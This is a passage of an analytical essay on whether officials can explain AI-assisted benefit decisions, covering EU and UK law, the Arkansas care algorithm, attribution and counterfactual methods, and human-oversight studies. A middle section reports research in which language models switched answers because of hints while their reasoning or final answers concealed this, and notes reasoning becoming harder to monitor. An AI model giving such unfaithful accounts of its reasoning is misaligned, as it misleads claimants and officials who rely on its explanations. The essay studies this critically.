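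The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which contain the duties to design systems for human oversight, to give users instructions about a system's limitations, and to tell people when a listed high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amended timetable does not postpone it. On the face of the text, the article has applied since 2 August 2026.

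A claimant may not be able to rely on Article 86 yet, for two reasons. First, the postponed sections include the article that classifies systems as high-risk, so a department could argue that no system legally has that status until December 2027. Second, the Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already in use when the postponed rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly, but it gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply. A department could argue that this transitional rule also covers Article 86, and no court has settled either point.

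Even if the right applies now, officials must honor it without the help the postponed duties would give them. A caseworker may have to explain the system's role before the Act requires the supplier to tell her department what the system does badly.

### The gap in UK data protection law

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Articles 22A to 22D replaced the original Article 22 in February 2026. Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as the health information in most disability claims.

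Article 22C requires the organisation to give the person information about a significant automated decision and to let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows the government to make regulations about these matters, including what counts as meaningful human involvement.

None of Articles 22A to 22D gives someone a right to an explanation of an AI-assisted decision in which an official was meaningfully involved. A claimant can therefore demand less under these provisions when an official has considered the case seriously. That may be reasonable when the official gives full reasons of her own, but the articles don't require her to give any. Any such duty would have to come from the benefit legislation or the case law on fairness. British courts don't have to follow *SCHUFA*, but they may take it into account, and a claimant could still argue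 that an official who almost always follows a score is not meaningfully involved.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, asks for considerably more. Its guidance *What goes into an explanation?* says that organisations must still meet the transparency requirements when a human is in the loop, and should consider telling people what the system recommended and how this informed the human decision. If a person was meaningfully involved, the organisation must also explain how and why she reached her judgement.

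The guidance describes six types of explanation:

- the reasons for the decision, in plain language;
- who is responsible for the system, and whom to contact for a human review;
- which data the organisation used, and how;
- what it did to make the system's decisions fair;
- how it made the system accurate, reliable and secure;
- how it considered the system's effects on individuals and society.

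The organisation should know which features most influenced the model's output. It should also be able to explain its value judgements. The section on fairness, for instance, expects it to say which definition of fairness it has chosen and why. The ICO accepts that not every recipient needs all six types of explanation, and that a claimant and an auditor need different amounts of detail.

The guidance is not a statutory code, so a claimant cannot win a case simply by showing that an office ignored it. It also needs revision, because the passage on transparency still lists the earlier rights to object and to obtain human intervention but omits the new right to make representations, even though a notice on the page confirms that the recent data protection reforms are in force.

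### Canada and Australia

The Canadian government has gone further for its own departments. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which first took effect in 2019, covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. For all but the lowest-impact systems, a department that refuses a benefit or service must explain the system's role, the data and criteria it used, its output, and the main factors that led to the decision. It must also tell the person how to challenge the decision. It does not have to explain the model's internal calculations. But the directive is an internal government instruction and gives individuals no separate right to sue.

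Australian federal law already entitles people affected by many administrative decisions to a statement of the official's findings, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision. From 10 December 2026, privacy legislation will also require organisations, including federal agencies, to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decision that computer programs make or substantially help to make. A claimant will be able to learn from the policy that an agency uses such programs, but not why one of them affected her case. After the Robodebt commission, the Attorney-General's Department began consulting in November 2024 on a broader framework for automated decisions in government, including possible safeguards for the people they affect.

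### Care hours that nobody could explain

Failing to explain a decision had severe consequences in Arkansas, where the state pays for aides to help disabled people at home. Nurses used to assess each person and recommend a number of hours. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups based on the answers to a questionnaire and allotted hours to each group. Many people lost a large part of their care.

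One of them was Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy. In a 2018 article for The Verge, Colin Lecher reported that her allowance fell from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. The nurse who assessed her could not tell her why. Lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas took up such cases, and serious mistakes came to light only through the litigation. The software did not account for diabetes, and an error in how it coded cerebral palsy had given hundreds of people the wrong number of hours.

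In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from using the system for the people who had sued. They had lost an average of 43 per cent of their hours of care, and some had gone without food or remained in soiled clothes. In 2018 a trial judge struck down the rule that had introduced the algorithm, because the department had not given the public proper notice. Neither court ruled on how an algorithm should allocate care.

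The nurse could have described everything she did, which was to visit, ask the questions on the form and enter the answers. That account would have been accurate but almost useless to Dobbs, because the cut resulted from what the software did with the answers. This is strong evidence that the "process" an official answers for should include the main factors behind a recommendation.

The kind of explanation suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* might have exposed the mistakes much sooner. If the department had checked how each person's hours would change with a different diagnosis, it could have noticed that diabetes made no difference. But no nurse had made the value judgement that people in Dobbs's group could manage with 32 hours, and even a correct explanation would have left unclear who had.

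### Two letters refusing the same claim

Suppose that a fictional care allowance is open to anyone who needs another person's help to wash or dress on at least four days a week. Ms Reed, who has arthritis, applies. An AI system summarises her medical papers and rates her claim as weak, and an official refuses it. The office might send her this letter:

> Dear Ms Reed,
>
> Our decision-support system has assessed your application for care allowance. It considered all the available information and determined that you do not meet the criteria. We have therefore refused your claim.
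>
> The system's methods are confidential, so we cannot comment on individual ratings. Please contact us if you have any concerns.
>
> Care Allowance Team

Or it might send this one:

> Dear Ms Reed,
>
> I have refused your claim for care allowance. To qualify, you must need another person's help to wash or dress on at least four days a week.
>
> You told us that you need help every day. Your occupational therapist, who visited on 3 March, wrote that you can wash and dress alone using a rail and a bath seat, except when your arthritis flares up, which is about two days a week. Your doctor's letter confirms the arthritis but does not say how often you need help.
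>
> An AI system summarised your medical papers and rated your claim as weak. The system gave the therapist's report as the main factor. I read that report and your doctor's letter before I decided. I preferred the therapist's account because she had watched you wash and dress. When the evidence is evenly balanced our policy is to pay, but I did not think it was.
>
> If you need help more often than the report says, please send us evidence, such as a care diary. You can ask us to reconsider by 14 May. If we refuse again, you can appeal to an independent tribunal, and our reply will tell you how.
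>
> J. Patel, Decision Officer

The letters would fare differently under each set of rules.

| Legal test | Letter from the Care Allowance Team | Letter from J. Patel |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate reasons in English law (*Porter*) | Fails: it gives no rule, no facts and no conclusion on how often Ms Reed needs help | Passes: it identifies the disputed issue and explains how the official resolved it |
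| GDPR Article 15(1)(h), if the rating effectively decided the claim | Fails: confidentiality alone does not justify withholding everything | Passes in part: it gives the main factor, but may also need to say what would have changed the rating |
| AI Act Article 86, where it applies | Fails: it omits the main elements of the decision | Probably passes: it covers the system's role and the main elements |
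| UK GDPR Article 22C, if nobody was meaningfully involved | Fails: it does not explain how to make representations, reach a person or contest the result | Probably does not apply, because the official appears to have made her own decision |
| Canadian directive, for a system above the lowest impact level | Fails: it omits the data, the criteria and the main factors | Nearly passes: it would need a little more about the system's data and criteria |

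The first letter would also cause the office trouble in court, because its statement that the system "determined" the outcome is evidence that no official exercised the power. The official may have read every page, but she would have to prove it with reasons written after the decision, which courts distrust.

Patel's letter includes the office's policy of paying when the evidence is evenly balanced, though none of these tests clearly requires it to. From this, Ms Reed can see which error the office considers worse. On appeal, she could argue that a therapist's single visit should count for no more than her own daily experience, so the evidence was balanced and the office should have paid.

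Patel also says what she read, which can be checked against the file. She does not claim that the rating had no influence on her, because people are poor judges of what influenced them. But if she never opened the therapist's report, her letter would be false, and worse than the other one because Ms Reed would have no reason to suspect it. The sentence about the main factor could also be false, because Patel has only the system's explanation to rely on. The CJEU requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied", so if the system's explanation of its own rating is wrong, Patel's letter is wrong too.

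## Can the system's own account of its reasons be passed on?

J. Patel wrote to Ms Reed that the system had listed the therapist's report as the main factor in its rating. That explanation could have come from a calculation, a test with altered data, or a paragraph that a language model wrote about its own output. An official can rely on some of these much more than others, and Ms Reed cannot tell from the letter which one was used.

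### Scores for each input

Feature attribution assigns each input a share of a system's output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed a method called SHAP. SHAP starts from the model's average output, before any of the person's details are included. It then adds the details one at a time and records how much each one raises or lowers the output. Because a detail's effect can depend on which others have already been added, the method averages that effect over every possible order.

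Suppose the average claim for the fictional care allowance gets a rating of 60 out of 100, and Ms Reed's gets 25. To keep the sums short, the system uses only two facts, the therapist's report and her diagnosis. If it used only the report, the rating would be 40, and if it used only the diagnosis, the rating would be 55.

| Order in which the facts are added | Effect of the report | Effect of the diagnosis |
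|---|---|---|
| Report first | 60 to 40: −20 | 40 to 25: −15 |
| Diagnosis first | 55 to 25: −30 | 60 to 55: −5 |
| Average | −25 | −10 |

The two averages account for the whole fall from 60 to 25. The exact calculation becomes difficult with dozens of facts, so software estimates the shares, often by assuming that the facts are unrelated, although some, such as age and diagnosis, usually are related.

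Patel could say from these figures that the report lowered the rating more than the diagnosis did, compared with an average claim. She could not use them to say that the report was accurate, that needing help on two days a week fails the legal test, or that she gave the report any weight herself.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the output has three properties they considered desirable, including that the shares add up to the result. But the proof does not establish that this division is the correct explanation. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) applied four methods, two of them versions of SHAP, to one model's prediction about one person and got markedly different results. One method gave a large share to the first item of data, while another gave the largest share to the ninth. The researchers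 argue that a complex model generally has no single true internal reason for a prediction. Each method measures something slightly different, and nobody can show that one is more correct.

Whoever provides the explanation can therefore choose the method whose answer is hardest to challenge. Bordt and colleagues see little harm in this when developers are looking for faults in their own system, because everyone involved wants the right answer. But when a bank refuses a loan, the bank and the applicant have opposing interests, and Bordt and colleagues conclude that such explanations cannot do what the law requires of them.

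A benefit refusal resembles the loan case. Patel may not want to mislead Ms Reed, but Patel's department or its supplier chose the method, and even an innocent choice could determine whether the letter cites the report or the diagnosis. The office can reduce this problem by choosing a method before any claim is disputed and recording the choice.

No explanation method can identify a factor that is missing from the data. Bordt and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic model trained on age and blood pressure. An explanation might point to age when the real cause of the disease was smoking, which nobody had recorded.

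### What would have changed the rating?

A counterfactual explanation describes how the facts would have to differ for the result to differ. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the example of a bank that refused an applicant a loan because she earned £30,000 but would have lent to her if she had earned £45,000. Ideally, the explanation changes the facts as little as possible and holds everything else constant. It can help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. Wachter and colleagues stressed that it shows how the result depends on outside facts, without describing the system's internal logic. The CJEU suggested an explanation of this kind in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

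Suppose a simpler rating tool gives every claim 10 points. It adds 8 for each day a week on which the evidence shows that the claimant needs help, and 6 for each medical letter. Anything below 40 counts as weak. Ms Reed has two days and one letter:

10 + (2 × 8) + (1 × 6) = 32

A third day would have brought her to 40, and two more letters would have brought her to 44. Both statements are true, but she cannot learn from them how to qualify, because the allowance requires four days. A claimant with three days would avoid the weak rating but still have no right to the money. Advising Ms Reed to send two more letters would be worse than saying nothing, unless they contained new evidence. But the statement about letters does reveal that the tool wrongly rewards the number of letters whatever they contain, and she could contest a decision that relied on it.

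Real systems offer far more counterfactuals to choose from. In a German credit dataset with only 20 items of information per person, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person and no principled way to choose among them. Wachter and colleagues propose giving people several, taking into account which facts a person can change.

A counterfactual is especially useful because an office can test it. Patel, or a colleague with access to the system, can change "two days" to "four days" in the file and run the system again. If the rating is no longer weak, the office has evidence about the system's behaviour that does not depend on the system's own account. The test covers only that version of the system and that change, and if the system's answers vary between runs, the office would need to repeat the test several times.

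Even a well-tested counterfactual may show only what would have changed the system's rating. If Patel would have refused the claim whatever the rating, Ms Reed needs to know what would have changed Patel's mind. Only Patel can tell her that, and she does so in her letter by suggesting a care diary that shows Ms Reed needs help more often.

### Reasons written by a language model

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone can also ask a model afterwards why it gave an answer. Either account can look like a memo from a colleague, but it is a faithful explanation only if it identifies what produced the output.

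Researchers have tested this by asking a model the same question twice, adding a hint towards a particular answer the second time. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably made the difference, and they check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the best-known experiments, which Chen and colleagues carried out in 2025 with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so an official should not take length as a sign that the account is complete.

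Young ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of those cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 40 to 90 per cent. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hint more often than smaller ones.

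These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 per cent in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier result, and he attributes the increase partly to his more explicit hints. The scoring matters too. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. A procedure that first searched for telltale words found that the reasoning acknowledged this hint 97 per cent of the time. When another language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, the figure was 54 per cent. A caseworker could likewise see a doctor's letter mentioned in a recommendation and wrongly assume that it affected the result.

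Young found that the models were least likely to acknowledge a false claim that they had given the same answer before, doing so in only 36 per cent of cases. This is especially awkward for a benefits office, because a claimant's file often contains an earlier refusal. Young did not test case files, but an office could do so by comparing the ratings with and without the earlier decision.

The second finding is that the hint was acknowledged more often in the chains of thought than in the final answers. In a rougher count based on keywords, it appeared in about 88 per cent of the chains of thought and 29 per cent of the answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93 per cent of the chains of thought and none of the answers. A caseworker who sees only a finished recommendation would therefore miss most of the acknowledgements, and the makers of commercial models often do not release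 the full chain of thought.

Commercial models have done poorly on medical questions as well. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini gave the wrong answer suggested by a hint in 74 to 85 per cent of cases. Claude acknowledged the hint about half the time, and the other two almost never did.

Asking the model to explain itself afterwards does not solve the problem. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes experiments in which text inserted into models' chains of thought reliably changed their answers, but the models seldom mentioned that text when asked about the change. A model can also write its own contribution scores and counterfactuals, without any calculation like Lundberg and Lee's. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compared the two kinds of explanation for deciding whether records refer to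 the same thing, and found that they agreed only weakly at the level of individual words. An office could get two explanations of one answer from the same model that point to different parts of the file.

Some researchers think the hint experiments are too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which tested three fairly small models, argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because every explanation leaves something out and the steps a model did write down may still have contributed to its answer. This is a good reason not to treat all written reasoning as invention, but it helps Ms Reed less. She needs to know about the factor that changed the result, and the written reasoning in these experiments omits that factor.

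An office also cannot count on the reasoning of newer models being easier to monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI said its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*.

### When the system drafts the official's reasons

A language model can also write the letter that the official signs. Caputo sees benefits in this, because a model with access to the file, the legal criteria and the findings could give every claimant an individual explanation. That would help people spot mistakes and appeal on the points that matter. Many offices now send something closer to the letter from the Care Allowance Team.

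But a draft can also give reasons that nobody had. Suppose the system rated Ms Reed's claim as weak because the file contained an earlier refusal, and Patel, who had many claims to finish that day, went along with the rating. She then asked the model for a draft letter, and it wrote the paragraph about the therapist's report. Every fact in that paragraph is true, and a tribunal that compared it with the file would find nothing wrong. But the therapist's report was not the reason for the rating or for Patel's decision.

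This would matter even if the report could justify a refusal. The office's policy is to pay when the evidence is evenly balanced, so somebody had to weigh the therapist's visit against Ms Reed's own account. The letter records that Patel did so and preferred the therapist's evidence. In this version of events, Patel never compared the two, and Ms Reed lost the chance that an official who compared them would have paid her.

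Caputo warns that models can cite factors that did not determine the result, or evidence that is not in the file. He adds that reasons written by people "present the same problem", because it is hard to see how an official reached a decision. He also thinks that people make more false statements than most of us expect, and that any error rate for AI should be compared with theirs. In Joseph McQueen's case, for example, the minister signed reasons drafted by his staff that misstated what he had considered.

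Caputo is right that banning AI drafts would not make official reasons honest, but drafting a letter still differs in practice from approving one. An official who has to finish the sentence "I preferred the therapist's account because" may find that she has no good reason to give, and go back to the file. A model will finish the sentence for her, and can do so for every claim in the office, so weak decisions will read as well as sound ones. Like McQueen's minister, an official who signs an AI draft needs to check that it matches her own reasons. A short note of her main ground, written before she asks for the draft, would help to show that she did. Without one, she may be defending reasons composed after the decision, which courts distrust.

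Caputo proposes that explanations cite specific evidence, that someone check the citations against the file, and that the agency test claims about the system's reasons by observing how the system handles similar cases. The first two steps would catch an invented medical report. The third could reveal that the earlier refusal had caused the rating, but none of the three would reveal that Patel had not weighed the evidence.

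### Checking the letter against the law

Another approach is to check whether the stated reason could legally justify the result, however that result was produced. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) builds such a check for CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. A language model translates the programme's regulations into formal rules, each linked to its source, and translates the explanation in the county's notice into the same form. A solver, a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true together, then checks the explanation, the outcome and the facts of the case against the rules. If they conflict, the solver identifies the provisions involved.

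In one case, San Diego County had ended a man's benefits because his income was too high for a household of one. His monthly income was $2,678.41, made up of $728.11 in earnings and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit. The researchers entered a limit of $2,082, and the solver found the explanation consistent with the law. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the explanation the same, the solver reported a conflict and pointed to the income rule.

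They repeated this with 50 appeal cases, ten for each of five subjects: income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. Each case appeared once with its real outcome and once with the outcome reversed. The solver classified every case correctly in four subjects and 90 per cent correctly in student status. It was less accurate at identifying which provisions were at fault. Its scores ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship on a measure that counts both missed and wrongly named provisions, where 1 is perfect.

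The test was easy. A letter that grants benefits because the claimant earns too much contradicts itself, and most readers would notice. The researchers also chose cases that depended on a single provision. The results show that the method can work, but not how often it would catch subtler errors in real notices, such as a missed exemption.

The check also depends on what people enter. The appeal decision in the San Diego case lists a second limit of $1,354, which the county used in its own calculation. The man's income exceeded both limits. If it had fallen between them, the solver's answer could have depended on which limit the researchers entered.

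Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla do not claim that their system can determine whether a decision was right. It cannot verify the facts, and they accept that formal rules do not fully capture discretion or open-ended legal standards. For Ms Reed's claim, it could confirm that needing help on two days a week fails a four-day test. It could not assess the therapist's credibility or detect whether Patel had relied on the ground in her letter, so a lawful reason that a model had made up for her would pass. An office could still use the check to stop letters that give no lawful ground, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof that an official considered the case.

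### Grounds that can stand without the system

Premise 2 is that an official can know the process and the values without tracing an adviser's internal deliberation. To check the process, a reader can cross out everything in the letter that comes from the system and see whether the rest still supports the decision. In Patel's letter, it does. Ms Reed can read the therapist's report, compare it with the four-day rule, and dispute Patel's reason for preferring it without knowing how the rating came about. The exercise shows that Patel has given a ground that someone else can examine, though it does not prove that the rating had no influence on her, which she may not know herself.

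Premise 2 is weaker where the rating settled a doubtful claim. The official then needs to know the main factors behind the rating, and a feature attribution or a chain of thought can only suggest what those factors were. If the office changes the suspected factor, runs the case again and gets a different rating, she can report that result. She should describe it as a test of the system and keep it separate from her own reasons.

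If the office cannot run such a test, and nothing in the file supports the rating, she has only the system's own account. She can report that account accurately, but she cannot vouch for it. Premise 2 therefore fails for any refusal that depends on the account, and she should decide the claim on the evidence she can check. Under the care allowance policy, the claim would then be paid if that evidence were evenly balanced.

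The value judgements behind the system's settings need separate evidence, because all these explanations take the settings as given. A counterfactual can show that Ms Reed's claim was 8 points short of the threshold of 40, but not who chose that threshold or how many deserving claimants they were willing to have rated as weak. Patel would have to get that from the people who chose it, or from a record they had left.

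## Do officials in the loop exercise their own judgment?

Patel's letter is a good answer to Ms Reed only if Patel read the therapist's report and weighed it herself. An official who approves whatever the system recommends has no judgment of her own to answer for, however carefully her department tested the system. So the argument depends partly on how people behave when they are given a system's recommendations.

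An official can exercise her own judgment and still judge badly. She may think hard about an AI system's rating and then reject it for a poor reason. She can still answer for that decision, because she can say what she thought and a tribunal can correct her. If she never considered the case, she has no reasoning of her own to explain. Much of the research measures whether people decide accurately, which is only indirect evidence of whether they decided for themselves.

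### The case against relying on oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that they all assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that most of the evidence contradicts this.

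Some evidence shows people deferring to machines. London police officers who checked a live facial recognition system's matches judged them correct about three times as often as they were. Other evidence shows people overruling machines and making things worse. American judges often rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

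These findings create different problems for accountability. The police officers may have exercised little judgment of their own, while the judges clearly exercised theirs, and a higher court or a journalist could ask them to defend the results. Green is right that neither group protected people from error, but only the officers' behaviour suggests that oversight existed in name only.

His second criticism is that oversight policies legitimise flawed systems. A department accused of using an inaccurate tool can reply that an official checks every case, and so avoid fixing or withdrawing the tool. Austria's public employment service, for example, praised the precision of an algorithm that helped decide what support jobseekers received. When critics objected, it described the algorithm as merely a second opinion. Such policies can also shift blame to front-line staff who had little control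 over the system.

Green finds a similar contradiction in *State v Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score when sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green asks why judges should use a score if it may never change a sentence. One possible answer is that a score can still be useful if it prompts the judge to reread the file.

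Better oversight would not answer all of Green's objections. A surveillance system that violates civil liberties does so even if officers catch every false match. He would therefore require agencies to justify a system publicly before adopting it, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

### Advice from an algorithm and advice from an expert

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) looked for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making*. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's future performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

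In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904, produced the same result. This is only partly reassuring, because the experiments compared two sources of advice, and participants could have deferred too much to both without favouring the algorithm.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that people in the Netherlands often stereotype negatively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It occurred whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

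Selective adherence is hard to detect in a single case. A caseworker might question a low rating for one claimant but accept the same rating for another because it fits what she already expected. Each file would show that she had considered the rating, and she might believe that she had treated both claimants alike. Only a comparison across many files would reveal the difference.

The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants, who again did not favour the algorithm over the expert. This time, the researchers found no selective adherence. They had run the experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness could fade. The civil servants may also have recognised what the experiment was about and answered more carefully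 than they would at work.

In a more recent and less encouraging experiment, human oversight did not prevent discrimination by an AI system. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in 2025 on 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. The participants were not public officials, but officials do similar tasks, such as choosing between applicants based on a file and a recommendation.

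### Screeners with the wrong score in front of them

Experiments like these use invented cases, and participants know that nobody will suffer if they make a mistake. A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed researchers to study real decisions. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that rates each report from 1 to 20, based on the likelihood that a child will later be removed from home or reported again. The county later discovered that the tool had been calculating some scores from incorrect data.

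In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate, since staff had no choice about those.

Staff did pay attention to the tool. They investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after they began using it, but they chose different ones. They investigated 71 per cent of the reports that the tool should have placed in its highest-risk category, up from 58 per cent before.

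Staff did not always follow the tool, though. They investigated only 66 per cent of the reports it put in the highest-risk category, even though screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate one. They investigated 57 per cent of the reports that the fault had wrongly put in that category.

The difference was larger when the tool had underestimated the risk. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated nearly 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, and about 30 per cent of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Staff had evidently noticed something that the displayed score did not reflect.

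This is good evidence that officials can use their own judgment with a score on the screen. But staff were much worse at spotting scores that were too high. Except in the highest range, they investigated overestimated reports about as often as correctly scored ones. That matters for benefit claims, because someone a system wrongly flags for fraud is in the same position as a family with an inflated score.

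The study has other limits. Many of the errors were small, and even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction, so nobody knows exactly how many reports staff should have investigated. The researchers also could not vary the working arrangements to find out which ones helped. They suggest it helped that staff could hear the caller's account, could look up the correct records themselves, and had learned the job before the tool existed. It is unclear whether people who start work with the tool already in place would do as well.

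### Do people and AI decide better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output.

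The researchers reported results as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64, a medium to large improvement), but slightly worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a caseworker does when granting or refusing a claim.

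Who was better to begin with made a large difference. One of the studies in the analysis gave people the same kind of AI help with different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The bird-spotters could reject its mistakes, but the review-readers were barely better than chance and had little basis for deciding when to disagree. The review-readers would have scored higher by accepting every answer, so they must sometimes have used their own judgment, which was worse than the AI's.

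This is a problem for public offices, which often buy a system because it predicts something better than their staff do. Green similarly argues that if an algorithm outperforms officials, they may find it harder to spot its mistakes than to make the prediction themselves.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, go further and infer from the analysis that better models may lead to worse outcomes, which does not follow. Suppose officials working with a weak system decide 75 cases in 100 correctly. The office then buys a system that would get 90 right by itself, and officials using it get 85 right. They do worse than the system alone, but claimants receive ten more correct decisions than before. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people using AI improved most over working alone when the AI was better than they were.

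The analysis is also limited to tasks with an answer that researchers can score, such as whether a photograph shows a particular bird. But whether Ms Reed's evidence is evenly balanced is partly a question of judgment, and the law gives that judgment to Patel. Most of the experiments also predate the language models that offices now use to summarise files and draft letters.

### Do explanations reduce over-reliance?

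Showing officials why an AI system gave its answer may not stop them from relying on it too much. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to performance.

Explanations can even do harm by leading people to trust recommendations more, including wrong ones, as they did in experiments Green cites. In one case, people trusted the system more although the explanation had nothing to do with how it worked. In another study, people who could see how a model worked were less able to notice its mistakes. A busy caseworker who sees a plausible reason beside a low rating may assume that someone has already checked the rating.

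But an average can hide cases where explanations help. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites research from Stanford suggesting that people use explanations when checking them takes less effort than doing the task unaided, and when they have a reason to care about the result. In the Stanford experiments, people tried to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. A marked route is easy to check because people can trace it to see whether it hits a wall.

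Few explanations of a benefit decision are that easy to check. If Patel reads "The therapist's report lowered the rating", she knows where to look but not whether the rating is right. A reference to the page where the therapist described Ms Reed's washing and dressing is easier to check, since Patel can read the passage in a minute. The Home Office's asylum summaries had no such references during the pilot.

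Officials still need explanations to tell claimants what counted against them. The experiments show only that an office cannot assume explanations will help officials catch more errors.

### Time, targets and the cost of disagreeing

A caseworker with a target of forty claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has just over eleven minutes for each. Justice Colvin thought it would take at least an hour to read the attachments in Joseph McQueen's case properly. Even a conscientious caseworker can't read a long file in eleven minutes, so on many claims she will have to rely on the summary.

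Targets also affect what she worries about. De-Arteaga and colleagues note earlier findings that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance on automation, and that people rely on it less when they expect to answer for their decisions. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave people a simulated flying task with an automated aid. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias. Having to answer for other things, such as speed, did not have the same effect.

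This supports the view that accountability can improve judgment as well as assign responsibility for it. But that depends on what the official expects her manager to ask about. If her manager reviews only how many claims she closes, being formally responsible for each refusal may do little to make her check it.

Disagreeing with a system can also take more work than agreeing with it. In Allegheny County, a screener could investigate a high-risk report without asking anyone but needed a supervisor's approval to leave it uninvestigated. Screeners still left about a third of these reports uninvestigated, so such a rule doesn't remove judgment altogether, but it does make agreeing with the system the easier option for a tired official. A benefits office could create the same imbalance by requiring a written justification only from staff who depart from a rating.

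Reliance on AI may also grow with use. Spatola reports that in his own experiments, systems that gave direct answers made people depend on them more over time and later miss even obvious errors. His essay is an opinion piece without figures, so it gives reason to test for the effect but doesn't show how large it is. If he is right, a short pilot with enthusiastic staff could make oversight look stronger than it will be a year later.

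Training helps only to a degree. Green cites research showing that automation bias persists even after people are trained and told to check the system's output. People also lose skills they no longer practise. A caseworker who has read only summaries for two years may be slower to notice what is missing from one.

### Language models in council offices

Much of the recent evidence from public offices about language-model tools comes from interviews. For *Fault Lines* (2026), Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and others involved with AI in UK public services between June and August 2025. Several interviewees worried that staff trusted AI output without thinking enough about it.

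One participant described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found, on reading the summary, that it was completely different from the assessment. The participant thought the person concerned might not have received the right care plan if the social worker had not read it. The story is second-hand, and offices hear about such errors only when someone catches them, so nobody knows how many colleagues have passed on a wrong summary.

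The social worker noticed the mistake because she could compare the summary with an assessment she knew. An official who has never opened the file has nothing to compare its summary with, and if the summary reads fluently, she has little reason to suspect a mistake.

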